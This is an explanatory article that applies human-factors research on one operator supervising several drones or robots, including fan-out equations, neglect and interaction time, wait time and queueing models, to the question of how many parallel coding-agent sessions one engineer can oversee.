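# How many coding agents one engineer can supervise: evidence from operators of multiple drones and robots

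## What it means to supervise several machines or coding sessions at once

Supervisory control means directing a machine by setting its goals, watching its progress and stepping in occasionally, instead of steering it continuously. This leaves the operator with attention for a second or third machine. Since the early 2000s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have measured how many drones or ground robots one operator can supervise. Software engineers now face a similar question with coding agents, programs that use a language model to write, run and test code from a written request.

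*Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes a typical drone scene, a simulation in which one operator supervises four armed drones. A map shows where they are, and a timeline beside it has a row for each drone, with coloured bars for flying to a target, circling over it, arming, firing, assessing the damage and going home. The drones follow their routes by themselves. The operator arms and fires the weapons at scheduled times, changes a route when a new threat appears, assigns each unexpected target to the most suitable drone and answers questions in a chat window. When two drones have targets due at the same time, the operator can try to resolve the conflict by requesting a delay for one of them, but the simulation rarely grants a delay for a target that is nearly due.

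In an ordinary case, an engineer might have three terminals (text windows for typing commands) open, each with its own coding session. A coding session is one running instance of a coding agent, working on one task in its own copy of the code. One session has been looking for a bug for several minutes and is still running tests. Another has stopped until the engineer decides what should happen to old user accounts. The third has finished, and the engineer now needs to read the four hundred lines it changed.

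An operator with several robots and an engineer with several coding sessions both have more to supervise than they can watch. Robot researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working at an acceptable level, and the same measure can be applied to coding sessions.

### Sheridan's five stages

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of work comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare supervisory control to an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Under the strict definition, the computer must also "close the loop", which means sensing the effects of its own actions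 and correcting them without waiting for the person. An autopilot that holds an altitude does this, as does a coding agent that runs a test, gets an error and edits the code again. They also allowed for one supervisor's station "fanning out" to many such controllers.

The supervisor's work is a cycle of five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (Sheridan and Hennessy write "instruct" for the second stage, while Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, writes "teach".)

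Planning means deciding what the machine should do automatically and when it should stop. The drone operator decides which drone should take which target, and in what order. The engineer decides to give the bug and the new feature to separate sessions, and what counts as finished for each. Teaching means turning the plan into commands. The operator sends a drone its new route, and the engineer types a prompt.

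Monitoring covers watching the automatic work and making small adjustments while it continues. A drone operator scans the timeline for a drone that will reach its target late. An engineer skims the messages scrolling up a terminal and may type a correction without stopping the session. Sheridan lists discovering that the machine has failed or completed its task as a separate job. This is easy with one machine but harder with four, because the person is usually looking at a different one when it happens.

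Intervening means interrupting the automatic work, either to stop one task and start another or to take over by hand. An operator pulls a drone off its route when a threat appears ahead. An engineer stops a session that has misunderstood the request, then gives it new instructions or fixes the code directly. Learning means applying lessons from all this work to the next plan. An operator who has seen late requests for a delay fail will start asking earlier. An engineer who has corrected the same mistake three times may add a rule against it to a file that every later session loads.

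Sheridan and Hennessy point out that these stages repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, an intervention leads back to new instructions more slowly, and learning informs planning over still longer periods. A person supervising several machines is in several of these cycles at once, usually at a different stage in each.

Sheridan had vehicles, power plants and factory robots in mind, so the fit with coding needs checking. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers who used agents on their own tasks, and asked each one to draw a diagram of how they supervised. The resulting scheme keeps planning and monitoring and rearranges much of the rest:

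- The initial teaching disappears into planning, because a plan in plain language already serves as the instruction. What remains of teaching is the follow-up prompt that corrects a result.
- Judging the finished work becomes a stage of its own, review. Sheridan had counted it as part of monitoring.
- Fixing the code by hand is a separate stage, which leads straight back to review.
- Learning becomes the updating of instruction files and other shared documents, so that the lesson reaches the agent as well as the person.
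- A new stage, "wait", covers the time when the developer leaves the agent running and does something else.

The "wait" stage matters most for the question of how many sessions one person can run, because it is where the second session comes from. One of the developers used the time to plan and hand over another task. Another sometimes watched YouTube. Drone operators do much the same whenever three drones fly on while they deal with the fourth, though Sheridan's scheme has no name for it. (The vehicle research uses the phrase "wait time" for the reverse situation, in which a machine needs attention and the person has not got to it yet.)

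Park and colleagues showed developers Sheridan's five stages before they drew their diagrams, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the drawings. The diagrams are therefore better evidence where they depart from Sheridan's stages than where they match them.

### From prompt to merged change

In a session with Claude Code, for example, the engineer types a request to the coding agent, which is made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent then gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, repeating these steps until the task is complete. If asked to fix failing tests, it might run the tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended), read the error output, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. A single request can set off dozens of such actions, and the engineer can interrupt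 at any point.

Two sessions that edit the same folder can overwrite each other's work, and each may end up testing a mixture of both sessions' changes. Engineers avoid this with git, the program most of them use to keep every version of a project. Git lets a project have several branches, which are parallel lines of versions. Anthropic defines a git worktree as a separate working directory that has its own files and branch but shares the project's history with the main copy. One session can then build a feature in one worktree while another fixes a bug in a second worktree.

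A new worktree is a fresh copy, so someone has to set up the project's supporting software in it again. Worktrees also aren't fully separate. In most setups, if the engineer tells Claude Code never to ask again about a command, that permission applies in every worktree of the project.

A session can stop before it has finished because the agent has a question or needs permission for an action. How often it needs permission depends on a setting. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a classifier checks most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the engineer.

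Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen that lists all of an engineer's background sessions under four headings: ready for review, needs input, working and completed. When a session has stopped, the engineer can open a small panel that shows the exact question and how many minutes the session has been waiting. The engineer can answer an ordinary question from that panel, but has to open the full session to answer a permission request.

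Work the engineer means to keep often ends in a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. (GitHub is a website where software teams store and discuss their code.) Reviewers read and comment on the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. A separate tab shows the results of automated tests, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. The change becomes part of the project when someone merges the pull request. Until then, the engineer still has work to do, even if the agent has finished.

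Other products have the same parts under other names. In OpenAI's *Codex app features*, a session is a "thread", which can run in the project folder, in a worktree or on a remote machine. The app pauses for approval, shows a diff, and notifies the engineer when a task finishes or needs permission.

### How parallel sessions became common

Running several coding sessions at once became more common during 2025. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented an agent that runs on remote machines and can work on many tasks in parallel. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on launch day, in *OpenAI Codex* (2025), that the user writes a prompt, the agent works in its own environment, and a diff comes back after about eight to ten minutes. The user can start another task during that wait. An OpenAI manager told journalists that the company's engineers already treated the tool like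 a morning to-do list, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*.

In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (October 2025) recalled that he had heard from engineers who ran several agents at once, but at first did not see the point. Someone has to review the code an AI writes, and he already found it hard to keep up with one agent, so he expected a second to put him further behind.

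A few weeks of practice partly changed his mind. He still reviewed and merged only one significant change at a time, but alongside it he ran tasks that added little to his load: prototypes to find out whether two libraries work together, questions about how existing code behaves, and small repairs such as clearing a warning. He also found that code built to his own detailed specification took much less effort to check. His original objection still held for significant changes, but it barely applied to a fair amount of other work.

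In *New trend*, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz that he had cut back on parallel agents because his mind could review only so much. Orosz had so far heard of only senior engineers using parallel agents successfully. He wondered whether their existing habits helped, since a senior engineer who leads a team often reviews the code of two to five streams of work and handles interruptions all day.

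Toolmakers then began adapting their products, and Anthropic released its agent view in May 2026. The announcement, *Agent view in Claude Code*, said that engineers had until then been juggling terminal tabs and keeping an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next. The new screen helps them in roughly the same way that the timeline helps the drone operator.

### Machines that are alike, tasks that are independent

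Most models of one person supervising many vehicles make the simplifying assumptions that the vehicles are independent of each other and all of the same kind. For example, *Teams*, part of an online survey of research on human-robot interaction, describes fan-out as an upper bound on the number of "independent, homogeneous robots" that one person can manage.

Homogeneous machines have the same abilities and, more importantly, make about the same demands on the operator. If their demands are similar, a researcher can measure one machine and apply the result to all of them, and a count such as "six drones" indicates how much work the operator has. The count is a poor measure of workload if one machine needs constant help and the rest need almost none.

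Tasks are independent when progress on one does not change what another needs. An operator can then deal with one machine and move to the next without thinking about how their tasks fit together. Crandall (2009), for instance, models a single operator with multiple independent vehicles. Independent tasks can still compete for the operator's time. Brzezinski and Cummings call their four drones homogeneous and independent, yet two of them can need the operator in the same ten seconds.

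Coding sessions fit the assumptions less well. An engineer's three sessions may run identical software, but if one is clearing a warning and another is redesigning the login system, they place very different demands on the engineer. Whether the sessions are independent depends on how the engineer divides the work. Anthropic advises users who run sessions in parallel to consider whether the tasks touch the same files, and to isolate them in worktrees if they do. Worktrees keep the edits separate while the sessions run, but the tasks still depend on each other because both changes have to work together in one program after the merge.

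### Why "how many" needs more detail

According to *Teams*, the number of robots one person can manage depends on how autonomous the robots are, what the task is and how the person can communicate with them. Some machines need more than one person each. At least two people typically manage a single drone, one to fly it and one to handle its cameras and other equipment, and one researcher argues that a search-and-rescue robot also needs at least two operators. Some researchers think "How many robots can one person manage?" is a badly formed question when the robots mainly gather information. Others would instead ask how many people a fixed number of robots needs.

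The number of sessions one engineer can supervise therefore depends on how autonomous the sessions are and what the task is. Three sessions in manual mode may interrupt the engineer all afternoon, while the same three in auto mode may run until they finish. Willison could add a research question to his day with little extra effort, but not a second significant change to review.

The required quality matters as much, and people are more likely to leave it unstated. In the drone simulation, the mission sets the standard. A drone that arrives early can circle over its target, but arming and firing take 6 to 14 seconds, and a drone with less time than that left in its slot counts as late. Coding work rarely has such an exact standard. A team may accept a prototype that runs once, or it may want a person to understand every line before the merge. An engineer can run many more sessions under the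 first standard than under the second, so the counts are not comparable.

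## The fan-out equation and how it was tested

Suppose each coding session can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the engineer's attention before it can continue. During those 20 minutes, the engineer can give four other sessions 5 minutes each, and then the first session needs attention again. The engineer can therefore keep five sessions going, and a sixth would have to wait.

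The fan-out equation puts this reasoning in general form. The 20 minutes are the session's neglect time (NT): how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The 5 minutes are its interaction time (IT): how long a person must attend to a machine to bring it back to peak performance, after which it can be left alone again. Fan-out (FO) is then

FO = NT/IT + 1

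*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the "+ 1" in the same way. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the operator can attend to three more robots while the first runs alone, for a total of four.

### Two versions of the formula

The equation dates from 2003, when Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. They called this share robot attention demand:

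attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The session in the example takes 5 minutes of the engineer's time in each 25-minute cycle, so its attention demand is 0.2. The other 0.8 is free time. Five such sessions use up all the engineer's time, so fan-out is 1 divided by attention demand. That gives (IT + NT)/IT, or NT/IT + 1.

An engineer working at full fan-out has no spare time for email or for a session that needs seven minutes instead of five, so the formula's result is best read as an upper limit.

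A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a slightly different formula:

FO = AT/IT

AT is activity time, the time a machine makes effective progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. It differs from neglect time when an operator watches a working machine. For example, an operator who doubts a robot's distance sensor may watch to make sure it stops in the right place. That time counts as activity time but not as neglect time.

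Olsen and Wood connect the two quantities with a third, O, the share of interaction time in which the machine keeps working:

AT = O × IT + NT

A car is almost always moving while the driver steers, so O is about 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so its activity time is about equal to its interaction time. Fan-out is therefore about 1, meaning that a person can drive one car at a time. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0, but it may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out is very high.

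Dividing the last equation by IT gives AT/IT = NT/IT + O. The two fan-out formulas therefore differ only in their final term, which is 1 in the 2003 version and O in the 2004 version. Their results never differ by more than one machine. The 2003 formula counts every machine the operator is looking after, including the one being attended to at the moment, while the 2004 formula counts the machines making progress at any one time.

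In the coding example, if the session pauses while the engineer reads its question and types an answer, O is 0, activity time is 20 minutes, and AT/IT is 4. The engineer looks after five sessions, but at most four run at once. If the session keeps working while the engineer reads its changes, O is 1, activity time is 25 minutes, and both formulas give 5.

Under either formula, fan-out rises when neglect time goes up or interaction time goes down. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes raises the 2003 result from 5 to 9, and so does halving the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich warn that changing one can affect the other. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might run alone for much longer, but writing the orders could take so long that its attention demand went up. An engineer who spends an hour on a specification to gain an extra half hour of unattended work has a similar problem.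 A longer run may also produce more code to review, which adds to interaction time.

They also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A coding agent that needed 40 minutes for the same task would have a fan-out of 9 instead of 5. The engineer would still finish one task for every five minutes of attention, so the four extra sessions would not increase the day's output.

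### Measuring how performance falls with neglect

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich showed this with a neglect curve, which plots a machine's performance against the time since an operator last attended to it. On a single trip, a simple robot moves towards its goal at full speed until it reaches a tree and stops, so the curve is a step. Because the distance to the nearest tree varies, the average over many trips declines gradually. Neglect time is how long this average takes to fall below the acceptable level, and it is shorter when there are more trees.

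Crandall and colleagues measured neglect curves with real operators. They also measured a recovery curve, which shows how performance rises once the operator returns to the robot. Performance may keep falling for the first few seconds, while the operator works out what the robot has been doing. The neglect curve and the acceptable level of performance determine the neglect time, and the recovery curve determines the interaction time.

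An operator who has one robot and nothing else to do will rarely neglect it, so the researchers needed a distraction. Forty students who had never driven the robots each guided a simulated one through mazes in three ten-minute sessions. A student could attend to the robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it, and the computer locked them out for a random time. Meanwhile they guided a second robot or, if that one was also running alone, did two-digit sums. The software kept recording the neglected robot's performance, defined as its progress towards the goal divided by the progress it could have made at top speed on the best route.

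The study compared three ways of controlling the robot:

- With a joystick, the student steered it continuously.
- With point-to-point control, the student told it what to do at the next junction.
- With scripted control, the student laid out a series of waypoints for it to follow.

After 30 seconds of neglect, a scripted robot was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under the other two kinds of control were at or near zero. Crandall and Goodrich's *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* reports that the joystick brought a robot back to peak performance within a few seconds, about ten seconds sooner than the alternatives.

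These curves don't carry over well from one setting to another. Crandall and colleagues repeated the measurement with a real robot in a condemned building, using eight students and Tetris as the distraction. The scripted robot again tolerated neglect better, but errors in estimating its position often made it miss its waypoints, and its peak performance was lower than under point-to-point control. Scripted control had been the better choice overall in the simulator, but in the building the choice depended on whether the operator cared more about performance or free time.

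It would be harder to draw such a curve for a coding session. The maze software could calculate the remaining distance to the goal at every moment, but a half-finished program has no equivalent measure. The number of passing tests is a rough substitute, but it may stay at zero for most of a successful run. Olsen and Goodrich note that even in the maze, a robot can be closing in on its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can be quickly building the wrong feature.

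### Whether a mixed set of machines is manageable

The fan-out formulas assume that all the machines make the same demands. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues replace the count with a test of whether one person can manage a particular set of robots. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. An earlier paper, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003), required only that the robots' attention demands add up to no more than 1, which is a looser rule.

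For identical machines the two rules give the same answer. For coding sessions of different kinds they can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Session | Runs alone for | Needs attention for | Attention demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the login system | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.33 |
| Fix a bug | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.20 |
| Clear compiler warnings | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 0.10 |

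The attention demands add up to 0.63 and seem to leave the engineer more than a third of the day free, but the warnings session's nine minutes run out while the engineer spends ten minutes on the login system. This set of sessions therefore passes the 2003 rule but fails the 2005 one. The engineer can either interrupt the login work and lose time switching, or let the warnings session sit idle for a while, which is probably fine for a low-priority task.

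Crandall and colleagues also used the curves to predict how well a mixed team would do. They measured two kinds of control with 13 people, then added up the expected performance of each robot in every possible team of three. Another 24 people then ran those teams in a search for nine goals. The predicted times were close to the real ones in simple mazes, but teams made up mostly of point-to-point robots finished complex mazes much faster than predicted.

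The operators of those teams reduced their workload by parking the robots in different parts of the maze and waiting for a goal to appear near one of them. They ignored any robot whose area stayed empty. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the model treats each robot's task as independent. Even so, the predicted ranking of the teams almost matched the real one, so the method was better for choosing between arrangements than for forecasting times.

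### Why neglect time measured in advance came out too long

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any operator. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results did not fit the fan-out equation, because the neglect times were much longer than those in actual use. Video recordings of people at work suggested three reasons:

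- Operators could see trouble coming. A robot heading for a dead end could have run until it got stuck, but people redirected it early.
- Operators did not trust the robots to solve small problems, so they set nearby goals that they were sure the robots could reach.
- The researchers had no good measure of how much of a robot's activity took place while the operator was attending to it.

The first two reasons apply directly to coding. An agent may be able to work for an hour, but if the engineer reads its plan after five minutes and corrects it, or only gives it ten-minute tasks, that hour doesn't affect how many sessions the engineer can run. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), a later paper, deals with this by separating how long a robot can operate alone from how long people expect it to.

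Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, the average time from when a robot receives a command until it stops making progress or receives another command. This fitted the equation better and was much easier to measure. But activity time depends on the operator as well as the robot, so a more nervous operator will produce a lower figure with the same robot.

Measuring activity time also requires a way to tell when a machine is making progress. This was easy in the simulation, because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. An engineer could use a coding session's log to measure the time from each prompt until the session stops or the next prompt arrives. But that measurement would include time spent on a mistaken approach.

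### The four parts of interaction time

Interaction time is harder to measure than activity time because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts, each of which has a counterpart in coding.

Monitoring and selection means checking on all the machines and deciding which one to deal with next. An engineer does this by looking down a list of sessions. Software can make the choice instead, but Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways this can fail. If a security system shows a guard each camera in turn, a fast intruder may slip past between views. If it shows the camera that has detected the most movement, it will keep showing the guard trees on a windy night.

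Context switching means recalling a machine's goals and problems when turning attention to it. An engineer does this by rereading enough of a session to remember what the agent was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought context switching was probably the main cause of an upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

Problem solving means analysing the situation and choosing what to do, such as deciding what should happen to old user accounts. A smarter machine can take over some of this work, but it can also make the work harder if the person has trouble predicting what the machine will do.

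Command expression means turning the decision into input. Operators in the simulation did this by dragging a marker with the mouse, and an engineer does it by typing a prompt. Olsen and Wood found that this was a minor part of the total with several robots.

The first two parts should take longer as the number of machines grows, because the operator has more machines to check and more situations to keep track of. The equation treats interaction time as fixed, but an engineer who measures five minutes with one session should expect a higher figure with five sessions, and therefore a fan-out of less than 5.

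### The plateau and task saturation

The most direct way to measure fan-out is to give people more and more robots and record how much they get done. Results should improve with each robot until the operator has no attention left, and then level off, forming the fan-out plateau. Results may instead decline if the extra robots keep needing attention.

Olsen and Wood judged that this method required too much testing. If the plateau could be anywhere between 4 and 12 robots, researchers would have to test about eight team sizes, each with many people, on tasks that could take from 20 minutes to several hours. Instead, they gave each person far more robots than anyone could use, counted how many were active at regular intervals, and took the average as the fan-out. They acknowledged that the surplus robots were a distraction.

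Both methods can go wrong when the task doesn't have enough useful work for as many robots as the operator could control, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation. For example, a third robot doesn't help when there are only two targets to reach. Crowding has the same effect. In the early trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, where there was little room to get many of them moving. People then concentrated on the robots that had moved ahead and left the rest behind. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved the problem but made the search less realistic.

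Saturation also set in much earlier when people could see the whole maze and only had to steer robots to known targets instead of searching for them. The researchers therefore hid every area no robot had visited yet.

Saturation can also hide spare human capacity. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search five buildings for bombs with six robots. People working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots in use, and those in pairs kept 2.19 each. The pairs used more robots in total but did not find more than twice as many bombs as one person. The researchers think that extra robots could do little to speed up a search of only five buildings.

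An engineer with only two tasks ready to start is in much the same situation. Running two sessions that day doesn't show whether the engineer could have handled four.

### The search races

The main test of the equation was a series of races in the simulated maze. Olsen and Wood first paid students individually, but some took the money without trying hard, and their fan-out was clearly lower than they could have achieved. In the races, eight people sat in one room at identical computers and competed for cash prizes. Each had 18 robots and had to find 10 hidden targets as quickly as possible.

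There were three types of robot, all with the same controls. A "simple" robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to its goal, but got trapped in dead ends. A "plan" robot could see a certain distance around itself and worked out the best route within that area, so it avoided small dead ends but not large ones.

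The first competition had an obstacle density of 35%, and each person ran eight races. The second was identical except that the density was 22%.

| Obstacles | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
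| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Smarter robots and emptier mazes both raised fan-out, and activity time rose with it. The researchers used the last column, interaction effort, to test the equation. They could not observe interaction time, so they substituted interaction effort, which is activity time divided by fan-out. They reasoned that this effort should depend on the controls, which were the same for everyone. If the equation was right, interaction effort should be the same for every type of robot. It stayed near 3 throughout, and the differences between robot types were not statistically significant.

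A third competition halved the screen resolution in each direction, so people had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 46% for simple robots, 25% for bounce robots and 26% for plan robots. The researchers expected a worse interface to raise interaction effort, but under the equation the rise should have been the same for all three types. They attributed the difference to the very low fan-out of the simple robots, which had dropped to 1.12. People rarely dealt with more than one robot at a time, and they spent most of their time entering commands and very little planning.

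The fourth competition varied the robots' speed. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so it needs attention sooner. When bounce robots went from speed 3 to speed 15, activity time fell from 13.54 to 4.04 and fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, so people could not keep even one moving all the time.

Interaction effort for the bounce robots also fell, from 3.51 to about 2.5. Olsen and Wood took this as a sign that monitoring and context switching take less effort when fewer robots are active. That supports their account of the four parts, but it also means that interaction time varies, while the simple equation treats it as constant.

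### How far the calculation weakens the test

Interaction effort was calculated from the equation, so the equation had to hold for each row of the table. Only a comparison between rows could provide evidence against it.

That comparison is also a narrower test than it seems. Suppose a person gives 200 commands in a 600-second race, and each command keeps a robot moving for an average of 15 seconds. The robots then move for 3,000 seconds in total, so an average of 5 are moving at any moment. Interaction effort is 15 divided by 5, or 3 seconds, which is also the average time between commands (600 divided by 200). The two figures always match if activity time and fan-out are measured this way, because both come from the same record of commands and movement.

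In the races, people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had. The result could have been different, since smarter robots might have needed longer thought before each command. But the pace of commands reflects interaction time only if the person is always busy with the robots. Someone who daydreams for half the race gives half as many commands, so their measured interaction effort doubles even though the robots need no more attention than before. This may partly explain why the results became more uniform once there were prizes.

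The evidence that interaction effort stayed constant is also fairly weak. Each competition had eight people, so a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. At 22% obstacles, interaction effort was about 26% higher for bounce robots than for plan robots. That gap is as large as the effect of the worse display on those two types.

Unlike real robots, the simulated ones also never crashed or broke down, and Olsen and Wood expected people to trust them more. They concluded that the equation captures many of the effects of working with several robots, but that fan-out is more complicated than the equation suggests, particularly when fan-out is very low.

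### A later test with two to eight robots

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested both formulas more practically, by checking whether measurements taken with one number of robots can predict how many a person can manage. Twelve people sent robots into a maze to collect objects, in eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight robots. To pick up an object, the person had to find a given city on a map, which stood in for analysing a sensor image. Any robot still in the maze when the session ended was lost.

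The number of objects collected rose with the number of robots up to six, then levelled off. People with six or eight robots also lost more robots than people with two or four. The researchers concluded that the real fan-out was between four and six.

Neither formula predicted this reliably. NT/IT + 1 rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the session used for the measurements, and only sessions with six or eight robots gave a result in the right range. Counting the average number of active robots, as in the 2004 races, had the same flaw and came close only when people had eight robots. A version that added wait times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low.

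Neglect time changed a great deal with team size, while interaction time differed by only about two seconds between the smallest and largest teams, too little to be the cause. People with two robots had time to spare and used it to change a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. People with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. They also sent the robots deeper into the maze, which made the trips longer.

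An engineer who estimates their own fan-out by timing how long an agent can run untouched will probably get too high a number, as Olsen and Wood did in their first attempt. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) also found the older formulas too optimistic. Timing how long the engineer actually leaves a single session alone may instead give too low a number, because someone with only one session to watch will tend to interrupt it.

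## Waiting for the operator: queues and unnoticed problems

The fan-out equation works for the five coding sessions in the example only if they need the engineer's attention one at a time. If two sessions stop at the same moment, one has to wait. A session also waits if the engineer is reading email and doesn't notice for ten minutes that it has stopped.

Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, lists the assumptions that make the simple equation overestimate capacity. The equation assumes that requests arrive one at a time and that the operator handles them instantly, is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and always turns to the right vehicle. It also uses average times, so it leaves out short periods when every vehicle needs attention at once.

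### Adding wait time to the equation

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, revised the equation to include wait time (WT), the time a machine spends needing attention it is not yet getting:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the engineer's sessions wait three minutes on average before getting attention, fan-out drops from 5 to 20/(5 + 3) + 1, or 3.5.

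Cummings and Mitchell divide this wait time into two parts. Queueing time builds up because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a drone with a problem has to wait while the operator deals with another drone. The rest comes from lost situation awareness. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what each machine is doing, what that means and what will happen next. An operator who has lost it may not realize that a drone needs help, and the drone can then wait for anything from seconds to minutes. (A drone also waits while the operator works out what to do about it, but that delay is already part of interaction time.)

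The two parts affect the operator's time differently, although the revised equation adds them together. While one session queues, the engineer is working on another, and those minutes already count as the other session's interaction time. Adding them to the first session's total counts them twice. This may be one reason the version with wait times gave predictions that were too low in the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings. Wait time also depends on the number of machines, so a figure measured with four drones doesn't necessarily hold for six.

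Cummings and Mitchell describe the revised equation as a more conservative upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control. They did not intend it to predict the exact number.

### Waits in a four-drone simulation

They measured the waits in a simulation with four armed drones, like the one Brzezinski and Cummings described. Of the twelve participants, nine were military officers or officer trainees, and nine had pilot experience. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person flew two 30-minute missions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

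The researchers gave people one of four levels of decision support, with three people at each level:

- Manual support was a table of targets and times.
- Passive support showed the same information as a coloured timeline.
- Active support added warnings of periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule.
- Superactive support used the timeline too, but the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This arrangement is called management by exception.

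The average wait was 81.5 seconds during interactions, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds while problems went unnoticed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter missions and 72% in the busier ones. In typical cases, people forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

The software counted a wait as unnoticed if a drone needed attention and the operator was not doing anything else. Because it relied on mouse clicks and time stamps, it could not distinguish an operator who had missed a problem from one studying the screen before acting. Some of the 263.7 seconds may therefore have been thinking time.

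With data from the busier missions, counting the time spent waiting for the operator reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The reduction was 36% even with management by exception. The computer handled arming and firing, but people still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong and change the route. Similarly, auto mode in a coding agent removes most permission requests, but the engineer still has to notice when a session has finished or is waiting for an answer to a design question.

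Active support turned out worse than expected. When people using it had nothing specific to do, they fixated on the trouble the computer predicted and kept requesting schedule changes to get rid of it. Meanwhile they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed late in the busier missions. Their queueing time was as high as it was for people with the plain table.

The comparison between levels is weak because each level had only three people. The 36% figure, for example, comes from three operators in one simulation. Overall, unnoticed waiting did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the four levels. The evidence that unnoticed waiting grows when more goes wrong is better, since all twelve people flew both missions and the difference between missions was clear. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalize.

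### A queue of coding sessions

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how much the simple equation overestimates when requests come at random. Suppose that each session still runs for 20 minutes on average and then needs an average of 5 minutes of attention, but both times vary widely. As is usual, assume that they follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common, a few are very long, and the time already spent doesn't help predict how much is left. Assume also that the engineer notices every request immediately and handles one at a time.

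This is a "finite-source" queue, because requests come only from a fixed number of sessions, and a session that is already waiting can't make another one. The calculation uses the ratio of interaction time to neglect time, r = 5/20 = 0.25. With N sessions, the relative likelihood that k of them need attention is

N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) × r^k

For four sessions, this gives values of 1, 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.094 for zero to four sessions needing attention, which total 3.22. For 1/3.22, or 31%, of the time, no session needs attention, so the engineer is busy for the other 69%. Each minute of attention produces an average of four minutes of running time, so an average of 0.69 × 4, or about 2.8, sessions are running.

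| Sessions | Engineer busy | Average number running | Average time in queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 1.5 | 1.0 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 2.2 | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 2.8 | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 6.2 minutes |
| 8 | 97% | 3.9 | 16.3 minutes |

With perfect turn-taking, five sessions would keep the engineer busy all the time, and four would always be running. With random timing, the engineer is idle for a fifth of the day and an average of 3.2 sessions are running. The engineer has nothing to do when all five are running, and cannot save that time for when three stop together.

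Extra sessions help fill the gaps, but each adds less than the one before. A fifth session raises the number running by about 0.4. The next three together add only about 0.7 and raise the average wait to more than 15 minutes. The number running can never exceed 4, the neglect time divided by the interaction time.

In practice, sessions probably need the engineer in a pattern somewhere between these random times and perfect turns. An engineer can start sessions at different times, or give one a long task before beginning a difficult review of another. But tests that fail for a shared reason can stop several sessions at once, making the queue worse than in the table.

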